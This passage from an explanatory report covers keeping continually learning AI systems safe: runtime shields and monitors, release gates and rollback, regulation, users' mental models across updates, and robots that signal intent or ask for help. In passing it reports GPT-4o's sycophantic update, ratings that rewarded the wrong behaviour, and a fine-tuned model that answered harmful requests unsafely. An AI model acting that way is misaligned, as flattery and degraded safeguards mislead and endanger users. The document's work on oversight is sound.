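Another approach checks the system's actions before the system takes them, instead of restricting changes to its weights. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a shield that compares each proposed action with formal rules about what may happen over time, and corrects any action that would break them. The shield uses only the system's observed behaviour, a simplified model of the surroundings and the rules. It does not depend on how the learner works, so updating the learner does not invalidate it. The shield also improved learning in most of the experiments.

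Engineers have long used a related design called Simplex, originally to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment and to replace controllers while the equipment was running. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A much simpler safe controller can stop the machine or keep it stable, and a monitor determines when to switch between them.

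The monitor must switch to the backup controller while the backup can still keep the system safe. Take a car travelling at 20 metres per second whose backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so the monitor has to switch before an obstacle is closer than that. If the engineers can only prove braking of 4 metres per second squared, the distance grows to 50 metres and the learning controller must give up control 10 metres earlier, even if the brakes are better than that. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by calculating the region from which a backup can recover under current conditions and choosing among several backups. The system kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

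All these designs need a precise definition of what is unsafe. The shielding paper says the main drawback of its method is that it needs an approximate model of unsafe actions, and argues that this is unavoidable when the safe choices depend on the situation. For a coding assistant, the rule "never delete a file outside the project" is easy to enforce, since software can compare the file's location with a list. The rule "never mislead the user about whether the code works" is much harder to enforce, because the checker would have to determine whether the code works and what the user understood.

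The checker also depends on accurate information about the situation. If a car's camera system mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the monitor will approve an action that is safe only if no pedestrian is there. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, accept that verifying a large model directly is impractical. They propose that the model report objects, distances and its own uncertainty in an explicit form that other software can check against the safety rules, and answer "unknown" when the evidence is poor, though the report can still contain perception errors.

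Anisimov and colleagues raise a different objection to shields. A shield can hide that the learner has forgotten how to behave safely, because the machine as a whole still looks safe. If the shield then fails or someone removes it, nothing protects the user. Counting how often the shield steps in would give an early warning, because a rising count shows that the learner is proposing more unsafe actions.

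### Release gates, removable additions and rollback

Most commercial products depend on simpler controls. Cursor runs standard tests before each new checkpoint. These tests are a release gate, a set of conditions that an update must meet before it reaches users. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues designed a US Navy prototype with an explicit release gate, described in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023). The prototype is meant to eventually track aircraft on the decks of ships. Each of its networks has an active set of weights that keeps learning and a reserved set that changes only occasionally.

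The active weights must meet the safety and performance standards before they can replace the reserved ones, and a human supervisor must approve the change unless the operator has switched off that step. Even then, the system makes the change only if the reserved weights no longer meet the standards, or if the operator has set it to seek the best performance and the active weights are better. A monitor tests for forgetting and can alert staff, start retraining or shut the system down.

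Goodman and colleagues tested the design on images of rotated digits, a task very different from those on a flight deck. A network trained on digits turned by up to 10 degrees correctly read 100% of those turned by 10 to 20 degrees, but only 22% of those turned by 90 to 120. Retraining during use extended the range of rotations the network could handle when the rotation changed slowly, but made no significant difference when it changed quickly. The true labels of live images are unknown, so the monitor had to rely on confidence scores, which tended to fall as accuracy fell. The researchers left the parts of the design meant to predict and certify future performance for later work.

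Companies have a reason to weaken a gate, because it slows learning. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel points out in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February and released it to the public in June. If models learned mainly from their users, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning, and a competitor with a weaker model could have used that time to catch up.

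Developers can make updates easier to undo by storing them separately. LoRA, a common technique, leaves the original weights untouched and learns a small addition to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the addition Alssum and colleagues used would contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the matrix's 16.8 million weights. Deleting the addition restores the original model exactly, but storing an update separately does not make the updated model safe. Alssum and colleagues used LoRA throughout, and after plain fine-tuning the model answered 66% of harmful requests unsafely.

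Separate additions also help contain damage. If each customer has one, a bad update affects only that customer, and the company can remove it without changing the others. The lessons inside one addition are still mixed together, so removing a single bad lesson means going back to an earlier copy or training the addition again. Stored memory is easier to correct, because staff can delete a faulty note or script once they find it.

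Pausing stops further learning, and rollback restores an earlier version. Both require the company to keep old checkpoints, memories and tools together, because an old model might misuse notes written by a newer one. Rollback also takes time, as it did with GPT-4o, and after several months the stored version may be badly out of date.

### Should a deployed system stay frozen?

The simplest limit is to forbid all updates. Supporters of freezing a system this way argue that engineers can test it thoroughly, catalogue its faults and establish how well it performs before anyone relies on it. A system that keeps learning can acquire new faults after testing ends.

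Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, reply that a fixed system does not stay as good as it was when tested, because its own actions change its surroundings, outside conditions change, people's goals change, and situations arise that training never covered. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement loses accuracy as its joints wear. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

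Their argument applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the system continues to receive a trustworthy measure of its success. Their main commercial example is Lyft, which in 2021 began using a system that learned from completed rides how to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. The system brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened waiting times. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft compared the old and new methods by switching back and forth between them in live use.

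These results show that learning in use can improve revenue and waiting times, but they are not evidence about rare accidents. A trustworthy reward is also hard to ensure. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings show that a plentiful signal can reward the wrong behaviour. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a worn sensor could feed false readings into the learning, and they recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that engineers can switch on if the learner behaves badly.

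Even if a general-purpose assistant is frozen, its test results may not predict how often it fails in use, because tests cover only a sample of situations and the mix it encounters still shifts. Continued learning may reduce failures in the situations that matter most, but it makes every failure rate uncertain.

The two sides are closer than they appear, because periodic retraining falls between them. Behdin and colleagues accept it as a form of continual adaptation, though they would prefer the system to trigger its own updates. Their other main example, Cursor's Tab, has fixed weights for an hour and a half or more between releases. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how often to update and whether people or the system should trigger the updates. The best interval depends on how quickly the old version's performance declines and how much harm a bad update does.

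Suppose the failure rate of a company's frozen system rises by 0.1 percentage points a week. One update in ten goes wrong and adds 8 points to the failure rate for a week, until the company rolls it back. If the company updates every n weeks, the average failure rate rises by 0.05n points from decay and 0.8/n points from bad updates.

| Weeks between updates | Added by decay | Added by bad updates | Total |
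|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

In this calculation, updating every four weeks is best. If the world changed ten times more slowly, the best interval would be about 13 weeks. Better tests or a faster rollback would favour more frequent updates. The calculation leaves out irreversible harm, and an average is a poor basis for the decision where one bad update could kill people.

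### How certifiers treat learning systems

Regulators in established fields have mostly approved fixed designs. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety case, the usual instrument in aviation, rail and nuclear power. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. Once engineers have checked the system against fixed requirements, the argument stays largely the same until the design changes. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning followed this pattern, covering models that finish learning before approval and excluding learning in flight.

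The US Food and Drug Administration allows some planned changes to medical devices. When first seeking approval, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future updates and how it will check them. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that the manufacturer must show in advance that these updates are safe, and suggest that a proven box of weights (a range for each weight within which the verified property holds) could supply the evidence. This approach would suit a scanner that adapts to new cameras better than an assistant whose future learning can't be specified in advance.

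The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats high-risk systems that continue to learn similarly. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and documented it. Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. The law therefore permits learning after release, but the exemption from reassessment covers only changes the provider could describe beforehand.

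Patel doubts that any rule built around a release date will last. If a model's weights change every day in response to millions of sessions, the moment between training and deployment no longer has special significance. Patel thinks it unwise to fix a safety regime in law now, and suggests that governments that do want to evaluate AI companies inspect them monthly or quarterly.

Regular inspections would let outsiders thoroughly examine the current system, including any faults that developed after release. But a model that updates daily would go through about 90 versions between quarterly inspections. On average, 45 days would pass between a fault appearing and the next inspection, or 15 days if inspections were monthly. The company would also know the inspection dates in advance unless the inspectors chose them.

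Continuous assurance is meant to close these gaps. Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that draw on live measurements, so that a change in the system or its performance prompts a review of the claims that depend on it. They note that many organisations build on models that an outside owner can update without notice. These organisations cannot promise an inspector that the approved version is still in use. In the proposed scheme, government bodies or accredited outsiders would check each safety case, and a shared registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could trace changes.

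Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, also expect continual learning to weaken rules that rely mainly on tests before release. They see monitoring after release as a possible answer, though they say much will depend on how developers implement continual learning. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act already requires some monitoring of this kind.

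Live monitoring covers only what someone has decided to measure. A dashboard built from OpenAI's release tests would have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy. Inspectors who ask the system new questions have a better chance of finding faults that nobody thought to measure. Regulators could combine the two by requiring companies to keep dated copies of their systems and by sending inspectors early when a live measurement moves outside an agreed range.

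## What happens to people's expectations when the system changes?

Developers and inspectors can test a system before they rely on it, but most users learn what it can do by using it. After six months with a coding assistant, a programmer has a fair idea of which jobs it can do alone and which need checking. This idea of what a system will do and where it fails is called a mental model. The user is often the last person who could catch a mistake, so safety depends on the mental model being right. An update can suddenly make the mental model wrong, even if the product looks the same.

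### Automation surprises in the cockpit

Research on this problem began with machines that did not learn. In the 1980s airlines introduced flight management systems, computers that fly an aircraft along a route the crew has entered. These systems have many modes, and some switch automatically when the aircraft reaches a target or a safety limit. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, collected cases of "automation surprises", in which such a system did something its pilots did not expect.

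A survey was sent to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes or features they did not understand. Of the pilots with at least 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 67% disagreed that there were modes they did not understand, compared with 28% of those with fewer hours.

In one report, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but the crew did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft stayed level past the point where it should have begun its descent. Once the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

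Differences between software versions led to 54 reports, the most for any single kind of fault. The airline was flying three slightly different versions at the time, and they required different formats for entering an altitude restriction during the approach. Pilots typed an entry that worked on one aircraft and got an "Invalid Entry" message on another, often when they were short of time. Some of these cases contributed to altitude violations. The trouble came from pilots carrying habits from one version to another, and it could have happened even if no version was worse than the others.

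Sarter and Woods then had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. But when asked how they would abort a take-off at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out the necessary step of disconnecting the automatic throttle. Below 64 knots, it pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot has pulled them back. Pilots could go years without discovering such a gap in their knowledge, because they rarely abort a take-off at that speed. Success in everyday use is therefore weak evidence that a person's mental model of a system is right, much as good test results on ordinary requests are weak evidence of how an AI system will handle unusual ones.

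### Guessing what a language model can do

Pilots have manuals and formal training, but people who use a chatbot mostly generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make these generalisations. Survey participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task.

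For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. They reacted more to mistakes than to successes. According to a statistical model fitted to the survey, the average chance of revising an estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

People can be badly wrong when they use a model's performance on one task to predict its performance on another. Llama-2 70B, for example, correctly tracked which positions three football players held after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical puzzle. People who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the second puzzle. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises related evidence that people make such predictions fairly well about other people, but do poorly when they apply the same reasoning to a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental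 Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, and still expect this after seeing evidence to the contrary.

A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues compare a model that can do only arithmetic with one that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who learns the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. The same user may conclude that the second model is good at all mathematics. If a third of the questions they then give it are about single-variable calculus, a third of its answers will be wrong. The user's beliefs help set the shares p in the failure-rate formula given earlier.

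The researchers compared how well eight models' performance matched people's expectations. GPT-4 was the best match for users willing to rely on an answer that seemed more than 50% likely to be right, but the worst for users who required 99% confidence, apparently because its good answers made people too confident in its other answers. The difference at the 99% threshold was small, with all eight models scoring between 0.379 and 0.392. The models are also now several generations old, and the researchers estimated people's beliefs with the fitted model instead of asking about each answer directly.

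In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

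Participants bid an average of $0.27 to use the tool after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If they had expected exactly the success rate they had seen, the value of using the tool would have fallen by $0.20, from $0.45 to $0.25, but their bids fell by only $0.06. Uncertainty about their own skill may explain some of this gap, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves. Failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, although the researchers had expected them to put people off more. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a system whose pattern of errors is unlike a person's, as long as they can learn the pattern. Calculators are an everyday example.

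Expertise in the subject also seems to help. In *SciPredict* (2026), language models predicted the results of scientific experiments, and experts' ratings of each prediction's difficulty and feasibility were a better guide to the models' accuracy than the models' own ratings. Still, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that, for most of the models it tested on programming tasks, the models' forecasts of their own success separated successes from failures better than chance.

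### A better version can make the team worse

What people learn about a system applies to the version they learned it on. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and continues to trust its predictions for them.

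Bansal and colleagues borrow a term from software engineering, where a backward-compatible update still works with older programs. They call an update compatible with a user's mental model if the new version is right in every case where the user trusted the old version and it was right. When a system has many users with different mental models, the developer can aim for a stricter standard, under which the new version is right wherever the old one was. Few updates meet this completely, so the researchers measure how close an update comes with a compatibility score:

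C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update broke nothing, and a score of 0 means that it broke everything that used to work.

To study the effect on people, the researchers built a game in which a player and an AI assistant called Marvin inspect boxes for defects. Marvin recommends an answer for each box. The player can accept it, earning $0.04 if it is right and losing $0.16 if it is wrong, or do the task alone, which always gives the right answer but earns nothing. The researchers chose the boxes' true labels at random, so players could learn when to trust Marvin but not how to spot defects. For instance, Marvin's errors might all be on blue squares.

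Marvin starts out right 80% of the time, which makes accepting every recommendation worthless on average:

0.8 × $0.04 − 0.2 × $0.16 = 0

A player who recognises the cases where Marvin, the game's AI, fails can do much better. After 75 of the game's 150 rounds, the researchers replaced Marvin with a version that was right 85% of the time. For some players the update was compatible: if the old version made errors on all blue squares, the new one might make them only on small blue squares. For others, the new version made errors where the old one had been right.

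The compatible update improved the team's results, but the incompatible one left players worse off than if Marvin had stayed at 80% accuracy, because they had to discover its new errors through the losses those errors caused.

To see how large the loss can be, suppose the payoffs are the same, the old version is right on 80 of every 100 cases, and the user trusts exactly those 80. The new version is right on 85, but on only 70 of the 80 the user trusts, so C is 70/80, or 0.875.

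| | Old version | New version, before relearning | New version, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Earnings per 100 cases | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.40 |

The new version is also right on 15 cases that the old one got wrong, but the user still does those by hand and so gains nothing from the improvement. Each broken case costs $0.20, the lost $0.04 plus the $0.16 penalty. If the update broke more than 16 of the 80 trusted cases, which would put C below 0.8, the user would be better off ignoring the system.

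Relearning was easy in the game because players found out after every box whether they had been right, and Marvin's errors followed a simple rule about visible features. The doctor would have to wait weeks to see whether a patient came back, and might never work out what the new errors had in common.

### Why ordinary retraining breaks old answers

Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using real data on reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The table shows the results for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Accuracy here is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who had the outcome than to one who did not.

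| Prediction | Accuracy measure, old | Accuracy measure, new | Compatibility score C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Loan default | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Death in hospital | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

In the hospital data, the better model got right 40% of the cases the old model had got right. With small neural networks, the share was between 53% and 76%. The old models were trained on 200 examples and the new ones on 5,000, a much bigger change than most product updates, so these shares may be lower than usual. But the cause applies to standard training in general, which measures errors against the correct answers and ignores which errors the previous version made.

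Their remedy adds a penalty to the training error L:

L_c = L + λD

Here D is the new model's error on the cases that the old model got right, and λ sets how much extra those errors count. With λ at 1, a mistake on one of these cases counts twice as much as any other mistake. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, described earlier, this method lets the weights change freely and protects the old model's correct answers.

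Raising λ at first improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but further increases reduced accuracy more. Versions of the penalty that trained the new model to imitate the old one's confidence worked less well, because the new model also picked up the weaknesses of the less accurate old one. The researchers considered teaching users what had changed instead, but doubted that this would work for frequent updates or for changes too complex to summarise.

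### Language models lose answers too

Later research usually counts negative flips, which are cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. They link two accuracy figures in a simple way:

new accuracy = old accuracy − negative flips + positive flips

In the worked example, the score rises from 80 to 85 out of 100 because the updated system fails 10 cases it used to get right and gets 15 right that it used to fail. If a company announced this as a gain of five points, the update would still have changed the result in 25 cases.

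*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many updates between versions of open language models such as Llama and Phi, with rates above 60% in some cases. Many occurred in summarisation, partly because it is scored on a continuous scale, where even a slightly worse summary can count as a flip. Updates with the smallest performance gains tended to have the most negative flips, so users may have to do the most relearning for the smallest improvements.

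*MUSCLE* trains a small addition to the new model to make it more compatible with the old one. When Llama 1 was updated to Llama 2, this cut negative flips on one multiple-choice task from about 10.3% to 6.1%, and it mostly preserved the performance gains across tasks. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, used a simpler method, a weighted average of the old and new weights. This reduced negative flips while keeping the new model's better accuracy, and the blended model was no slower to run.

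These methods require a way to check whether each answer is right. Users may also rely on an assistant's tone, the length of its replies or its habit of asking before it acts, and a count of wrong answers would not show changes in any of these.

### Protests over GPT-4o

The best-documented public reaction to a replaced model came after 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

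Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence on GPT-4o. Some of these users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building their work around its outputs, and felt that the switch away from it had wiped out that effort. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion. Many users also objected that OpenAI had given them no choice, and Lai found that the loss of choice helped turn individual complaints into a protest about users' rights.

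Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a clear reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement, though a post could count towards two reasons. About 11% mentioned personal support or a shared working history, the category closest to a mental model built up through use.

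Complaints elsewhere were often about reliability. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a Reddit post by a user who had relied on GPT-4o for criticism of fiction and found that GPT-5 responded as if it had read a story it had not. Another user reported that GPT-5.1 was returning nonsense in ten seconds on tasks that normally took a minute. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese and English users who missed a warm companion, and others who found the new model's reasoning weaker or its performance uneven.

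Such posts show what upset people, but not how often their expectations were wrong. People who use a protest hashtag are not typical users, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu sorted the posts with a language model, GPT-4o mini, so the percentages also depend on how the model classified them. Users can also misjudge what has changed. Many called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, concludes that the change was not in empathy. The posts also do not show whether people made more mistakes in their work after the switch, the effect Bansal and colleagues measured.

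The name "GPT-4o" had covered several versions, including the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. From September 2025, ChatGPT could also switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, whichever model the user had picked. Users could not be sure which system they were learning about. Software developers had more control because OpenAI offered them fixed, dated versions. But Wu notes that the newest of these was from November 2024, and that OpenAI never released a fixed version of the later GPT-4o that people had been using in ChatGPT.

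### When updates are continuous and personal

GPT-4o was removed on a specific date, so users knew when to look for differences. A system that learns all the time has no such date, and users may still be learning what to expect after one update when the next arrives.

Suppose the user in the worked example has relearned and now trusts the system on the 85 cases in every 100 that it gets right. Each later update keeps accuracy at 85% but makes the system wrong on ten of those cases, and the user needs 100 cases to relearn. The user earns 75 × $0.04 − 10 × $0.16 = $1.40 on the first 100 cases after each update, and $3.40 on every 100 after that until the next update.

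| Cases between updates | Average earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.40 |
| 200 | $2.40 |
| 500 | $3.00 |
| 1,000 | $3.20 |
| 10,000 | $3.38 |

The old version, frozen at 80% accuracy, earned $3.20. If updates come more often than once every 1,000 cases, this user would be better off with the less accurate system that never changes.

Frequent updates are usually smaller than this, but broken answers can compound like the small safety losses described earlier. If each update broke 0.1% of the right answers and none recovered, about a tenth of them would be lost after 100 updates, or three weeks at Composer's pace. A developer would see this loss by comparing the latest version with the one users had learned to trust, but comparing each version only with the one before would give a reassuring C of 0.999 every time.

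When a system learns separately from each user, users also can no longer rely on one another's experience. If every doctor in a hospital uses the same frozen system, a doctor who notices that it makes errors on elderly patients can warn the rest. If each doctor's copy has learned separately, that warning may be wrong for a colleague's copy, and so may a published review or the developer's test results.

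But a personal system could also make compatible updates easier. Bansal and colleagues proposed the stricter standard of protecting every previously correct answer because tracking each user's mental model and giving each user a different version seemed too difficult. A company whose assistants learn separately already has a different version for each user, and records of which answers each user accepts without checking. It could penalise new errors most heavily in those cases and let the system change more freely elsewhere. Acceptance is an imperfect sign of trust, though, since people also accept answers when they are tired or in a hurry.

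Users ask for some personal changes themselves. A programmer who tells an assistant to test on the local database expects it to keep doing so the next day. But it is hard to know how far the lesson will spread. In the experiments with stored lessons and fine-tuning described earlier, learning from one kind of task could change how readily a model refused harmful requests. A user correcting a database setting is unlikely to think to check for that.

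No study seems to have followed people for months as they used an assistant that was learning from them, while testing how well they could predict its behaviour. Bansal and colleagues studied one abrupt update in a game with immediate feedback, and research on negative flips compares pairs of versions without involving users. Vafa and colleagues measured what people infer from a single answer, and noted that these inferences may change as people get to know language models better.

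In their cockpit research, Sarter and Woods found that pilots tended to stick to a small set of familiar methods, and switched to simpler controls when the automation became too complicated or time was short. Users of a changing assistant might likewise give it only the few jobs they feel sure about. That would limit the harm from its new errors, but users would also miss its new abilities, and the system would get feedback on a narrower range of work.

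## How can a learning autonomous system let people predict its next action?

Robots, self-driving cars and software agents carry out many steps without an instruction for each one. Someone working beside such a system needs to know what it will do next, early enough to make room for it or stop it. If the system keeps learning, its past behaviour becomes a less reliable guide, so the person depends more on its current movements, questions and warnings.

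### Predictable motion and legible motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished two properties that roboticists had tended to assume went together. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out early.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express each property as a probability. They assume that observers expect efficient movement, so a path becomes less likely as its cost C, such as its length, increases:

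P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(goal) is how likely the observer thinks the goal is before the robot moves. Predictability depends on the first probability and legibility on the second.

Suppose a robot's hand starts 40 cm in front of a row of two cups, one 10 cm to its left and the other 10 cm to its right. Its goal is the cup on the right. The observer at first thinks both cups are equally likely to be the goal, and every 5 cm of travel adds a penalty of 1 unit. The table compares the observer's belief about the goal after the hand has moved 20 cm forward on a direct path and on one that first swings out to the right.

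| | Direct path | Swinging path |
|---|---|---|
| Total length | 41.2 cm | 45.6 cm |
| Distance still to go to the right cup | 20.6 cm | 20.6 cm |
| Distance from there to the left cup | 25.0 cm | 32.0 cm |
| Chance the observer gives the right cup | 71% | 91% |
| Likelihood of the path, if the observer knows the goal | 1 | 0.42 |

The swing makes the goal clearer but is less than half as likely to be what the observer expected. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) scores the legibility of a whole path by averaging the probability assigned to the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early part.

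Dragan and Srinivasa tested these ideas with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They scored more for an early correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Their scores averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing.

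Other participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They rated the predictable paths 0.8 points higher on average on a seven-point scale, but this did not hold for HERB. The researchers count the result for the human as support, although the printed p-value of 0.28 would not be statistically significant and may be a misprint. Both effects were small.

To find out what had gone wrong with the robot HERB, the researchers asked five more people how they expected it to reach, and each described a different movement. One thought its large hand would knock over another object, while someone else expected it to move one joint at a time. An engineer therefore can't make a robot predictable just by choosing an efficient path, because people differ in what they think the robot can do.

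In another experiment, bending the robot's path further from the direct one improved legibility only up to a point. Viewers of the most exaggerated path were less confident halfway through, and more of them thought the robot was heading for neither object.

None of these robots learned, and learning could make a legible movement misleading. Suppose the robot in the cup example discovers a cable on the table and learns to swing right on every reach. Halfway through a reach for the left cup, an observer who still expects efficient paths would give the right cup a 91% chance. The observer could learn the new habit, but Dragan and Srinivasa report from preliminary work that familiarity helps only to a limited extent, especially with less natural movements.

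Predictable and legible movement may help people work with a robot, as well as guess correctly when watching a video of one. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) reports signs that such movement improved performance, trust and comfort in a physical task shared by a person and a robot.

### A rule for when to ask

A robot cannot resolve every ambiguity by moving clearly. If someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, a clear reach towards the metal bowl only shows that the robot is about to make a mistake. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot give way or ask in such cases, and that it move more predictably as it becomes less certain.

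A robot needs a rule for when to ask for help, because one that always asks is no longer autonomous. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced one called KnowNo. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1. These numbers can be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how many options to keep.

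The developer first collects 400 example situations and labels the correct option in each. The score for an example is

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct option

so a high score means that the model doubted the right answer. If the developer wants the correct option to survive in 85% of new cases, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number 341, which is 85% of 401 rounded up. Suppose that score is 0.8. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and otherwise it asks the person to choose.

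The robot would ask if its confidences were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, but would go ahead if they were 0.90 and 0.05. The method works even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated, because a new case drawn from the same mix is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking. Ren and colleagues also tighten the threshold slightly to allow for an unlucky set of examples.

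In 50 trials, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which were included in its model. It completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. However, it asked for help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials, so it could rarely work unattended.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot can carry out the step it chooses. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee further assumes that the person answers the robot's questions correctly, which may be hard to ensure if the robot asks too often.

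Continued learning can invalidate the calibration in two ways. First, the threshold was set using the old model's confidences. Suppose the robot spends three months with someone who always wants the blue mug and becomes 95% confident that "my mug" means the blue one. When a guest with a red mug asks for "my mug", the robot no longer checks which one they mean, because its confidence in the red mug has dropped below 0.2. Second, the robot's behaviour can change the requests it gets. If people learn to trust it with simple jobs and start giving it harder ones, the 400 examples no longer represent its work.

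Recalibrating can restore the guarantee. When Ren and colleagues replaced the kitchen robot's language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, KnowNo still met its planning target, but the robot's rate of asking for help rose from 67% to 86%. Labelling 400 examples took an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. An updated model may suggest different options, so someone might have to label them again. If a robot's model were updated every five hours, as often as Cursor's Composer was, labelling could take up to four of those hours.

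### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Adaptive methods move the threshold during use, without a new set of examples. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the rule on which many later methods build. Let α be the error rate used to set the current threshold, and let "error" be 1 if the correct option was missing from the set and 0 if it was there. After each decision,

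new α = α + γ(target − error)

where γ is the step size. With a target error rate of 10% and a step size of 0.005, an error lowers α by 0.0045, so the system keeps more options and asks more often. Each success raises α by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one error.

Gibbs and Candès prove that the average error rate approaches the target for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an opponent. With these settings, the average after T decisions differs from 10% by at most 181/T.

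| Decisions so far | Highest average error rate the guarantee allows |
|---|---|
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 12% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% |

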